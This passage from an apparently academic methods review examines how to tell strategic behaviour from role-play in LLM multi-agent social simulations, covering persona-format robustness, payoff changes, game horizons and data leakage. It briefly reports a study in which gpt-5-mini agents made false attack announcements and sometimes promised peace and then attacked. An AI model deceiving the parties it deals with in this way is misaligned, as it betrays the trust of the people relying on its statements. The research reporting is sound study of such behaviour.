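Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much behaviour changes when a persona's layout changes but its content stays the same, which is close to a pure placebo change. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs described earlier. Both had the persona of a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent and stays competitive. The persona was written as a short paragraph, a bullet list or a table, with 30 runs of each.

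With the paragraph, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its moves. With the bullet list, it cooperated in 23.0%. The changes for all four models, in percentage points of cooperation, were as follows:

| Model | Paragraph to bullets | Paragraph to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
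| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The same team's position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 moved by 76 points and DeepSeek by about 1. The table above shows that the DeepSeek figure applies to one pair of formats. DeepSeek moved by nearly 8 points when the paragraph became a table, so it is steadier than the others but still affected by format.

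The paragraph and the bullet list aren't quite equivalent. The paragraph mentions staying competitive in passing, at the end of a sentence, whereas the list makes it a separate instruction. This difference could matter for some models, but it can't be the main explanation for GPT-5.2's behaviour, because the table contains nearly the same phrases as the list and GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of its moves with the table.

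The layout can even determine which of the two accounts the agent seems to fit. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against a fixed program that always cooperates. The persona had the same content in both layouts and told the agent to maximise its payoff. In the position paper's runs, the agent with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than the agent with the paragraph. Since cooperating with this opponent gives 3 points and defecting gives 5, the first agent must have defected in practically every round, which is the best reply to a partner that never retaliates, and the second in practically none. Someone who had tested only one layout would have called GPT-5.2 a strategist if it was the table and a loyal cooperator if it was the paragraph.

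Interaction often makes these effects larger. Switching from the paragraph to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, compared with 27 points on average against four fixed opponents. This is plausibly because both copies received the new format and then reacted to each other's defections. But for DeepSeek, the same switch had a larger effect against the fixed opponents (10 points) than against a copy (1 point), so an experimenter can't assume that a society will amplify a small disturbance or that it will smooth one out.

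In a second experiment, which is closer to a study of factions, Ye and colleagues put 100 agents on a simulated social network to discuss AI regulation. Each agent had a fixed stance. For 15 rounds, it saw its neighbours' recent posts and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers measured how far agents kept to their own side with a coefficient that is 0 if they mix at random and 1 if they interact only with agents who share their stance. Rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose lowered the coefficient by 0.194 for GPT-5.2. In the position paper, the same coefficient rose by 0.145, from 0.142 to 0.287, when the researchers rewired the starting network so that like-minded agents were more often neighbours. Changing the layout of the personas therefore shifted the coefficient at least as much as rewiring the network did.

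Gemini's coefficient fell by only 0.035, and the changes for Claude and for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which replaced V3.2 in this experiment, were not statistically significant. The agents also had no payoffs and could not change their minds, so the experiment shows which agents talk to each other but cannot show whether they would stay loyal.

### How large a persona effect has to be

The measured effect of removing a persona means little until we know how much the same society changes when the persona is only reformatted. If deleting a persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 50 points in this game, the effect would still be smaller than that of turning a paragraph into bullets. A 20-point effect in DeepSeek would be more convincing, because none of the tested formats changed its cooperation by more than 8 points.

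One way to make the comparison is to treat deleting the persona as another rewrite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a faction vote together 80% of the time with their original personas and 50% without them. Three reformatted versions give 78%, 81% and 76%. Deletion gives the lowest of the five figures by a wide margin. If the three versions had given 45%, 70% and 85%, we couldn't attribute the drop after deletion to the persona's content.

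The ranking alone is weak evidence, because deletion would come lowest of five one time in five even if it were no different from a rewrite. Reducing that chance to one in twenty requires 19 other versions. With fewer versions, the conclusion has to rest on the size of the gap between deletion and the rewrites. Ye and colleagues similarly recommend using several reasonable alternatives rather than a single pair of prompts.

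They also propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a way of organising such checks. It separates design-level changes to the simulated society itself, such as deleting a persona, from representation-level changes, such as reformatting a persona, which alter only how that society is described to the model. The design level has eight dimensions, including the choice of model, the agents' characters, their memory and the structure of the network. The representation level has five, including format, wording and the order of instructions.

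The accompanying Social Simulation Audit Card is a form on which researchers state their claim, list the changes that might undermine it, set in advance the criteria for whether the claim holds, report the effects of the changes, and then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. For example, a claim that factions depend on the network would be limited in scope if factions formed only in clustered networks. It would be sensitive to implementation if they formed only when the personas were written as bullet points, because the finding would then be about prompts rather than societies.

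Ye and colleagues consider the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to something. They agree, but reply that other fields have routines for dealing with this, such as repeating an analysis under many defensible choices. Another objection is that most laboratories can't afford to audit every dimension, so they suggest checking the choices most likely to produce the claimed result by accident, and checking more of them when the claim is bolder.

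The 75-point figure does not necessarily hold in every setting. Repeated games between copies may be unusually sensitive to small changes, because mutual cooperation and mutual retaliation both tend to continue once started. Reformatting might have little effect on a choice with one clearly better option. The placebo therefore has to use the same game and model as the ablation. The 90-point swing in the climate game is larger than any format effect in the table above, but it came from other models in another game, so it still needs its own placebo.

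### Bedtime stories and a shared pot

Irrelevant text makes a good control when the experimenter wants to know if the content of a story matters. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, used it in a public goods game, the shared-pot game mentioned earlier. Each of N agents gets 10 tokens per round for five rounds and contributes t of them. The pot grows by half and the agents share it equally, so an agent's payoff in a round is:

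10 − t + 1.5 × (total contributions) / N

With four players, an agent gets back 0.375 tokens for each token it contributes, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff in the current round contributes nothing. However, each agent ends up with 15 tokens if everyone contributes everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

Before the game, some agents received a story, described in their prompt as one their mother had read to them every night and as an influence on their behaviour. Eight of the stories had cooperative themes and two were nonsense. Other agents received either no story or an instruction to maximise their own reward. All agents ran on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024.

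When all four players had the same prompt, those without a story contributed 55% of their tokens over 100 games. The most effective story, called OldManSons, raised this to 96%. The two nonsense stories also raised it, to 66% and 72%, while the cooperative story based on the *Odyssey* raised it to only 71%. OldManSons therefore added 41 percentage points compared with no story and 24 compared with the better nonsense story, so more than a third of its apparent effect also occurred with text that had no theme. The introductory sentence about a mother reading at bedtime may explain part of that shared increase, since it accompanied every story.

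The remaining 24 points suggest that the content matters, as do the group-size results. With 32 players, each contributed token returns less than 0.05 to the player who gave it, so players lose more of each token they give than in smaller groups, and withholding tokens to punish one selfish player hurts 30 others. Yet contributions hardly changed, at 97% with the best story and 54% with none. Even agents told to maximise their reward contributed about half their tokens, in groups of four and of 32 alike. Agents that tracked their own returns closely would probably have given less.

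When the researchers replaced one of four players with a program that never contributed, the other three agents cut their contributions from 96% to 61% with the best story, and from 55% to 49% with no story. So the story set a starting level, and the agents adjusted it in response to what happened. They may have done this to protect their payoff, or because a character in a story about fairness would also object to a freeloader.

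Großmann and colleagues also assigned the prompts at random, so agents in the same group usually had different ones. Agents with the reward-maximising instruction did best, averaging about 91 tokens over the five rounds, and those with the OldManSons story did worst, averaging about 64. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the story's benefit. It follows from the rules, because all agents receive the same share of the pot and those who contribute less keep more. It also has little to do with factions, because agents saw only the group's total and every token they gave was shared equally, so two agents with the same story could not identify or favour each other. A version in which agents could send tokens to particular players would show whether a shared story leads them to form a faction.

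### Personas that endanger the agent

The experiments so far changed the persona and looked for a change in behaviour. *MafiaPersona* instead kept the persona and made it dangerous to reveal. Seven agents, each with a persona based on psychological traits, played Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf in which players vote on whom to expel. Under the rules, speech that revealed an agent's traits threatened its survival, so an agent that cared mainly about surviving would try to hide its persona.

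The agents failed to do this for at least one trait. A highly neurotic persona made them sound more nervous in all five model families tested (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI), by 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, even the smallest increase puts the average neurotic agent above about 96% of the agents it was compared with.

Other traits seem to have had weaker effects. The researchers' advance predictions held in 65.7% of 102 cases, modestly better than a coin toss. Two independent methods of identifying an agent's persona agreed 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

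The result fits the role-play account in that a persona persisted even when it put the agent at a disadvantage, but it doesn't rule out strategy. The agents may have tried to hide the trait and failed. In some cases, signs of the persona appeared in an agent's private reasoning but not in what it said aloud, as one would expect if the agent was responding to the threat. An agent can also sound nervous and still vote with whichever allies give it the best chance of survival, so an experiment on factions would have to check whether the persona changes how agents vote as well as how they speak.

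### Does removing the persona remove the goal?

A defender of the strategic account can object to most persona ablations because agents get their goals from their personas, and they need goals to follow incentives. If the experimenter deletes the prompt's statement that Petra is ambitious, she may have no reason to seek grain. Her alliances might then dissolve, as we would expect on either account.

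The objection seems right to me when the persona is simply deleted. The persona in the experiments by Ye and colleagues consists almost entirely of a goal, so deleting it would remove the agent's reason to act strategically along with the story. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* avoids this by instructing agents to act strategically, which gives them a new goal. But this creates another problem, because the two groups of agents then differ in their goals as well as their personas.

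A better design varies the biography and the goal separately. Petra can have her biography and an instruction to gather as much grain as possible, either one alone, or neither. If the instruction alone is enough for her to vote against Col, and she switches to Wim when Wim has more grain, the persona was mainly a source of motivation. If the biography alone produces the vote, and she sticks to it when Col's grain is gone, she is acting out the story. Großmann and colleagues in effect tested the goal without a biography when they told agents to maximise reward, but they didn't combine that instruction with the stories.

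A biography can't be perfectly separated from goals, because it implies them even if it states none. A model can infer that a commodities trader wants money and a monk doesn't, and the word "analytical" in a list of traits may suggest that an agent should calculate. Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving every agent the same explicit goal, worded identically, and by checking that agents with different biographies can all identify the option with the higher payoff. If the monk knows that Col's grain is worth more and still votes against Wim, experimenters can rule out confusion about the payoffs as the reason for the vote.

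Testing four combinations of biography and goal in five formats each, with 30 runs of every version, takes 600 runs. This costs little for a ten-round game between two agents, but is probably too expensive for a town of a thousand agents that live together for weeks.

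## Experiments that change the payoffs

An experimenter can also keep the personas fixed and change the payoffs. This is often a cleaner edit, because a payoff may be a single number in the prompt. But not every kind of payoff change distinguishes the strategic account from the role-play account.

### Reversals, margins and rescalings

In the invented village, Petra casts the deciding vote and gets half the grain of whichever villager she expels. An experimenter could change Col's and Wim's grain stocks in three ways while keeping Petra's grudge against Col's family the same.

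| Version | Col's sacks | Wim's sacks | Petra's gain from expelling Col instead of Wim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Reversal | 3 | 12 | −4.5 |
| Narrower margin | 12 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Rescaling | 120 | 30 | 45 |

After the reversal, the strategic account predicts a vote against Wim and the role-play account predicts a vote against Col. In the other two versions Col is still the more valuable victim, so a strategist who made no mistakes and an agent acting out the grudge would both always vote against him. A strategist who made mistakes would vote against Wim more often when the choice was worth half a sack than when it was worth 45. That pattern would be some evidence that Petra attends to payoffs, but changing the numbers can also change the story, because a man with 120 sacks in a hungry village sounds like a hoarder, and readers expect villagers to turn on hoarders.

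All three changes also depend on the agent seeing the new numbers, which made a large difference to the Qwen models in the climate game.

### Four games and five cover stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied the payoffs and the story independently. Their models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2) are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. Two players each cooperate or defect, once, without seeing the other's choice. The transcripts in the paper show the same four payoffs, arranged differently in each game:

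| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | The opposite of the partner's |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | The same as the partner's |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |

The five cover stories were a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

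GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting always loses points. When the players were colleagues, its behaviour did not differ significantly between any of the games. GPT-4 tended to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight and to defect in the other two. But when the players were friends, it cooperated in every game. LLaMa-2 was less extreme and responded to both the game and the story.

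To compare the two influences, Lorè and Heydari measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the language models' choices when it left out a particular game or story. By the average of their published scores, games mattered about 3.2 times as much as stories for GPT-4 and 1.2 times as much for LLaMa-2. For GPT-3.5, stories mattered about 3.3 times as much as games, but all its scores were tiny, so neither explained much of what it did.

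They conclude that GPT-4 sorted the games into two crude classes and missed the differences within each class. The payoffs also allow a more charitable reading, because an agent that simply maximized its expected points would produce the same two classes if it considered its partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. Defecting would then earn more on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma (6.5 against 3.5) and in Snowdrift (6 against 4), while cooperating would earn more in the Stag Hunt (6 against 4) and the Prisoner's Delight (6.5 against 3.5). In Snowdrift, such an agent should defect whenever it estimates its partner's chance of cooperating at more than one in six.

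The story about friends seems to have changed the goal, a problem that also affects persona ablations. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it wrote that the players shared the goal of maintaining their friendship.

Later models also behave differently in different games. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.2, in first rounds where agents had no record of each other. The models hesitated only slightly to cooperate in a trust game. But in a shared-pot game and a game of undercutting a rival's claim, all but the Gemini models chose the selfish option 50% to 100% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports the pattern in its title across providers and model generations. If that holds generally, a result about alliances from one provider's model is a poor guide to another provider's model.

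### Ten payoff scales

The payoff-scaling study by Han and colleagues changed only the scale of the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played suspects under interrogation, with penalties to minimise instead of points to collect. A player who defected alone received no penalty, and one who cooperated alone received a penalty of 10. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

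Each game lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. One line in each prompt gave the agent a cooperative or selfish persona, and neither player saw the other's. The five models made 200,000 decisions in 10,000 games. In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points.

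| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

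When the researchers shuffled the scale labels between games, differences this large between scales almost never appeared, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect of scale also depended on language. Grok's cooperation varied by 85.5 points across the scales in English, and every model's cooperation varied about twice as much in its most sensitive language as in its least sensitive. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept this flaw so that their prompts would match an earlier study's.

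A change in behaviour when the stakes change doesn't by itself show that an agent is paying attention to its payoffs, because the direction of the change matters too. In these games, players know that the tenth round is the last, and each does better by defecting in it. Nothing can then reward cooperation in the ninth round, so each player should defect there too, and the same argument, called backward induction, runs back to the first. The logit rule predicts that error-prone strategists make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, so they should defect more often.

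GPT and Grok moved the other way, but Grok did so unevenly. It cooperated in 27% of its decisions at the smallest scale, 82% at a scale of 0.25, 63% at 0.5, 91% at 2 and 65% at 100. If Grok were only making fewer mistakes as the penalties grew, its cooperation rate would not rise and fall like this. Han and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Larger payoffs produced more unconditional defectors in all 80 settings they simulated.

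Their data suggest that habit also influences the agents. For all five models, an agent's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. Grok was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it had just cooperated, but only 19 points more likely if its partner had. The two figures were much closer for Claude, at 29 and 24. In a society, an agent that mostly repeats itself could look like a loyal member of a faction while barely responding to its allies.

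### The selfish persona that cooperates

Oddly, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona when no penalty exceeded 1. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less with the selfish persona, and GPT's persona effect nearly disappeared. Qwen and Grok cooperated more with the selfish persona at every scale.

The cause of the change at small payoffs is unknown, but the study offers several possible explanations. One is that the story and persona stay the same while the numbers shrink, so the text may have relatively more influence. That could strengthen a persona's effect but would not by itself reverse it. Another is that models represent fractions differently from whole numbers, since fractional rewards are rare in ordinary text. Formatting alone does not seem to explain the change. For Gemini, adding a third decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 point, whereas raising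 the scale from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by nearly 10.

An ambiguity in the word "cooperative" may better explain why Qwen cooperated in 7.2% of its decisions with the cooperative persona and 79.8% with the selfish one. In an interrogation, a cooperative suspect may be one who helps the police, which means betraying the other suspect. The researchers think this ambiguity is the most likely reason, though they did not test it. If they are right, Qwen was acting out its persona faithfully, but in a sense they had not intended. Moving the same payoffs to a setting without police, such as two fishermen sharing a lake, would test this. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the persona as intended at every scale, so the ambiguity doesn't affect all models alike.

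### When the future is short

Changing how long a game will last is a better test, because agents that follow incentives should betray more when the game is likely to end sooner. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and a partner who never forgives a defection, loyalty earns 16 points more than betrayal on average if the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, and 4 points more if the chance is 25%. At 75%, betrayal earns about 1.3 points more.

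*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments in which each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. At 10%, Gemini returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time after a partner had exploited it, and 20.2% of the time after it had exploited a partner. At 25%, these rates fell to 1.7% and 12.8%, and at 75% Gemini defected unconditionally. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the chance of ending rose, and cooperated unconditionally at 75%.

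Gemini did what the strategic account predicts, but textbooks teach this lesson with the same game, so it may have been repeating what it had read. OpenAI's models clearly responded to the horizon too, but in the direction that lost them points against anyone who defected. In one explanation from the older study, GPT-4 reasoned that two friends who would meet only once should cooperate because they would have no chance to make amends. The later models may have reasoned the same way, but this is a guess.

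Other evidence is less favourable to the strategic account. In *CoopEval*, changing the probability of another round did not affect cooperation between repeated partners. When agents could see information about a partner's past, they cooperated more if the game was likely to end sooner, even though a good reputation is worth less when fewer rounds are expected. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Alliances that depend on reciprocity would be hard to sustain among such agents.

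A horizon test works only if the agents know how long the game will last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its first version on this point. That version had scored cooperation against the backward-induction solution for a game of known length, but the researchers had never told the models the length. When the horizon is unknown, sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium, so the cooperation rates of 89% to 95% were not evidence of irrationality.

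The comparison also needs to separate the effect of a game's length from the effect of knowing when it will end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) sets out a way to do this. Some sessions continue after each round with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so they last 1, 2 or 4 rounds on average. Others last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, and the prompt states the number. A strategist should defect throughout the fixed sessions, but with the payoffs above it can reasonably cooperate in sessions of the same average length if the probability of continuing is at least 0.5.

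In factions, a last-day betrayal like Petra's fits both accounts. To separate the end of the payoffs from the end of the story, an experimenter could tell the villagers in some runs that grain stops counting after day ten but village life will go on. In other runs, the experimenter could hold a farewell feast on day ten and keep counting grain afterward. Agents following incentives should betray their allies before the scoring ends, while agents acting out a story should do so around the feast.

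### Survival pressure in a small economy

Instead of pairs, *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) studies a society of five agents, each running on a different small model with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Agents spend energy on every token they generate and earn it by answering quiz questions, called jobs. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward. An agent with no energy shuts down until another agent donates some. Each version of the simulation ran five times, for 30 days each time.

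The cost of a reply was:

energy = 0.015 × tokens × (model size)^α

With α at 0.5, the 9-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 times as much energy per token as a 4-billion-parameter one. The experimenters also tried α = 0, which removes the penalty for size, and a version with half as many jobs. In every version, they told agents in some societies to maximise their own energy and agents in others to maximise everyone's combined energy.

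In the standard version, agents pursuing their own energy never donated. With the group goal, one small model spent 29% of its actions on donations, and nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which kept shutting down. The two conditions had the same energy rules and differed only in the goal given in the prompt. The donations could be a response to incentives, but an agent playing a selfless character would also follow the group goal.

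Removing the size penalty, by setting α to zero, actually changed the payoffs. No agent then shut down, and none donated under either goal. The change made token costs equal across models, but it also made the whole society richer by halving the cost of a token for the smallest models and cutting it to a third for the largest. The strategic account predicts that donations would disappear once they had no further use. But agents acting out a story about rescuing the fallen would also have had no reason to donate, because none had fallen.

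The donations were a poor way to pursue the group goal, because the largest model earned about 0.36 units of energy from jobs for each unit it spent. Reviving it therefore tended to reduce the group's total. Hansen and colleagues suggest that donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. The donors may also have miscalculated, or acted out a story in which good comrades leave nobody behind. One small donor shut down at least once in 40% of the runs with the group goal, but never when pursuing its own energy.

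Scarcity had a weaker effect than expected. With six jobs a day instead of twelve, the three smallest models still survived all 30 days when they pursued their own energy. In another version, agents could spend 10 energy to make a job worthless, but only one agent did so, four times. The others may have held back because sabotage used up a turn and harming a rival added nothing to their own energy. The agents formed no declared alliances, so the study shows how small models respond to scarcity and goals, but not whether factions would respond the same way.

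### Rule-based agents as a yardstick

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with simple programs whose preferences are known, which gives a baseline for judging whether a society's behaviour looks strategic. In the game, 20 agents build industry and armies, attack weaker neighbours to take their industry, and draw down a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The language-model agents all ran on gpt-5-mini, and their prompt included the false claim that green production could restore the biosphere.

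Each rule-based agent had fixed numbers that set how it divided production, how aggressive it was, how it treated risk and what kind of target it preferred. Every agent in a run shared the same numbers, which the researchers drew at random. For each language-model experiment, they found the 1% of rule-based runs that most closely matched it in resources over time and rate of attacks.

The rule-based runs that best matched the language-model societies clustered around particular preferences and reproduced the societies' overall course, so stories, conversation and planning aren't needed to explain the totals. The rule-based runs did not reproduce how behaviour changed when the researchers altered what agents could see and announce, but the programs had no way to read an announcement. The failure shows that language-model agents responded to information that the programs ignored, but not whether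 they responded strategically.

In one such change, the prompt stated how much of the biosphere was left. When the game began with a large stock, informed agents preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for uninformed agents. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that the information reduced depletion. When the game began with a small stock, informed agents made fewer attacks (223 instead of 284), but every society still collapsed. Using more of a resource that seems safe is a plausible response to incentives. The drop in attacks is harder to interpret, since conquering all the others was the only other way to win. Each condition had only five runs per starting level.

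The agents also announced whom they would attack next. 44% of their announcements turned out false when they had no permission to lie, compared with 65% when they did. In most of these cases, the agent either didn't carry out its threat or attacked someone other than the announced target, and some agents may have changed their minds. Agents promised peace and then attacked, as Petra in effect did to Col, in at most about 2% of announcements.

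A baseline better suited to factions would use two programs, one that always joins the best-paying ally and one that always joins the ally its biography suggests. Bhandary and colleagues did not do this. If a payoff change does not lead the two programs to choose different allies, it cannot show which one a language model resembles.

### Checking the calculation

An agent that ignores a payoff change may not have understood the change, which is a serious concern with older and smaller models. GPT-3.5's explanation of its choice in the Prisoner's Delight included the claim that 2 points were more than 3. GPT-4 mistook a Stag Hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, although it still cooperated. Newer models are better at arithmetic, but working out the payoffs in a society with many possible coalitions is much harder than comparing two numbers. Han and colleagues verified that their records assigned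 the right penalties, but they note that this did not test whether the models understood the game.

The experimenter can solve this by asking for the calculation separately. In the earlier example with exchanged values, A would get 4 points by joining its old friend B and 6 by joining C. The experimenter gives a fresh copy of the model the same rules and asks which partner would bring A more points. The question should ask about points because a model asked "What should A do?" may answer with advice about friendship. The copy must be fresh because an agent that has just answered the question might act differently in the society.

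Suppose the copies name C in 95 of 100 checks, but A joins B in 80% of runs. Poor arithmetic could then explain only a small part of A's loyalty to B. If the copies instead name B in most checks, A may be trying to follow its payoffs and failing, and the experimenter should simplify the game before drawing conclusions about role-play. The experimenter should also repeat the check with A's persona in the prompt. If the persona makes the model get the sum wrong, the story is affecting its calculation as well as its choice.

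In games with simultaneous moves, interpreting an agent's choices also requires asking what it expects its partner to do. GPT-4's choices in Snowdrift look sensible if it expected its partner to cooperate but crude if it expected defection, and we can't tell which it expected from the choices alone.

An agent that passes the check may not have made the calculation while it was playing. Lorè and Heydari limited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 50 tokens per reply and LLaMa-2 to 8, and asked for a choice without reasons, which left little room to work anything out. An experimenter can run the society again and give the agents space to reason before each choice. If A then leaves B for C, it already had the ability but wasn't using it. Telling it to compare the payoffs would be a different treatment, because that also suggests it should care about payoffs.

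## Experiments that separate recall from response to incentives

Even a well-designed payoff change can mislead if the experiment is already in the agents' training data. That data probably includes descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, the shared pot and most other famous games in social science, along with what people did in them. When a group of agents reproduces one of these results, they may be responding to the payoffs and to each other's behaviour, or they may be repeating what was in their training data. Researchers call the second possibility data leakage or contamination. This recall belongs to the role-play account, but persona ablations can't detect it.

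### The naming-game dispute

The best-developed argument about recall concerns the naming game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes its simplest form. Two players meet at random, and one picks a name for an object from its own list of names and says it. If the listener also has that name, both players delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. No player sees the whole population, yet they all end up using the same name.

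In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in May 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten single-letter names. Both players in a pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last five interactions and described a two-player game without mentioning a population. Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on one letter by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer.

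Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. The researchers traced this bias to how agents used their memories. In one two-letter game, an agent with a particular history of two failures picked M 84.8% of the time. With M and Q swapped in that history, the agent picked Q only 45.1% of the time. When the researchers added enough agents that always used a rival letter, the other agents switched to it.

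Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. The first was that the simulation's code cut an agent's list down to the last name that had matched, so it was trivial that the agent chose that name again. The second was data leakage. They showed the game's description to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that agents forming a convention would look the same as agents reproducing what they knew about such games. They doubted that disguising the game with odd symbols would help, since its structure would still be recognisable,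 and suggested inventing a new game.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the list-cutting rule as a standard part of the naming game. They argued that the rule makes two players agree, but different pairs can agree on different names, which makes agreement across the population harder. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a population. The models always answered that they were playing one opponent, so they had apparently not recognised the population experiment. An agent replaying a known ending should stay with the established name, but committed minorities overturned it, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a weaker name even without a committed minority.

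I think the reply rebuts the claim that agents replayed the ending, because they couldn't have learned which letter would win from anything they had read. A simple calculation also supports the reply. In the two-letter game, agents almost always repeated a name after a first success (99.4%) and switched after a first failure (97.3%). That rule alone could not have produced a convention, because a match changes nothing and a mismatch turns one M and one Q into one Q and one M, so the totals stay the same. Agreement must have come from how agents used their longer histories.

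The reply is weaker against the claim that agents recalled a habit. An agent might have learned from its training text to use whatever name most of its recent partners used. That habit would produce a convention and would also let a large enough minority overturn it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces each agent with a table of probabilities for its next word, given its memory, and closely reproduces the behaviour of groups of language models. The tables contain no knowledge of how the experiment ends, so the agreement comes from interaction. But the probabilities in the tables could come from training text, from the reward or from both. The original game can't separate these explanations, because the choice an agent would remember as correct is also the one that earns the reward.

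### Games in which the remembered answer loses

Bin Tareaf designed games in which the answer a model would remember differs from the one the payoffs favor. His test suite, SILICA, includes the human comparisons mentioned earlier. In 9,115 runs, twelve open-weight models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shared-pot game with optional punishment, a set of bargaining games, a naming game and the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more.

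Each game has four versions. The first is the original. The second changes the cover story and the names of the actions but keeps the payoffs. The third changes the surface and shifts the numbers. In the fourth, the payoffs contradict the result in the human literature, as in these four games:

| Game | Usual human result | Payoffs in the fourth version |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation declines, with more defection in the last round | Cooperating always pays more |
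| Naming game | Everyone adopts one name | Players earn the reward for not matching |
| Ultimatum game | Responders refuse low offers | Refusing pays the responder 40 |
| 11–20 game | 17 is the most common request | The bonus goes to the higher request |

Bin Tareaf classifies behaviour in the fourth version by v, the share of decisions that fit the new payoffs. A model is classed as following the payoffs if v is at least 0.70, as following the script if v is at most 0.30, and as mixed if v is in between.

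In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder refuses, both normally get nothing, so accepting any positive offer earns more than refusing. People still often refuse offers below about a third of the points. If refusing instead earns the responder 40 points, a responder that follows its payoffs refuses every offer below 40 and accepts every offer above it. A responder that repeats the human pattern refuses 25 but accepts 37, so only offers between about 30 and 40 can separate the two. In the original design, seven of nine models never received such an offer, because the proposers were copies of the same model and didn't make one.

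Bin Tareaf fixed this by giving responders a set schedule of offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50. He also reported the point at which each model stopped refusing, because v alone is misleading here. Apart from 40, where both answers pay the same, refusing is right for six offers and accepting for two. A model that refused everything would score 75% and count as following the payoffs, as would a model that used the human cut-off and refused only offers up to 30. A model that accepted everything would score 25% and count as following the script, even though the script includes refusing low offers.

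The models responded to the new payoff in very different ways:

| Change in the cut-off when refusing paid 40 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Placed where the payoff required | 1 |
| Moved up, but fell short by Bin Tareaf's count | 2 |
| Moved down | 2 |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | 1 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| No clear cut-off in the new version | 3 |

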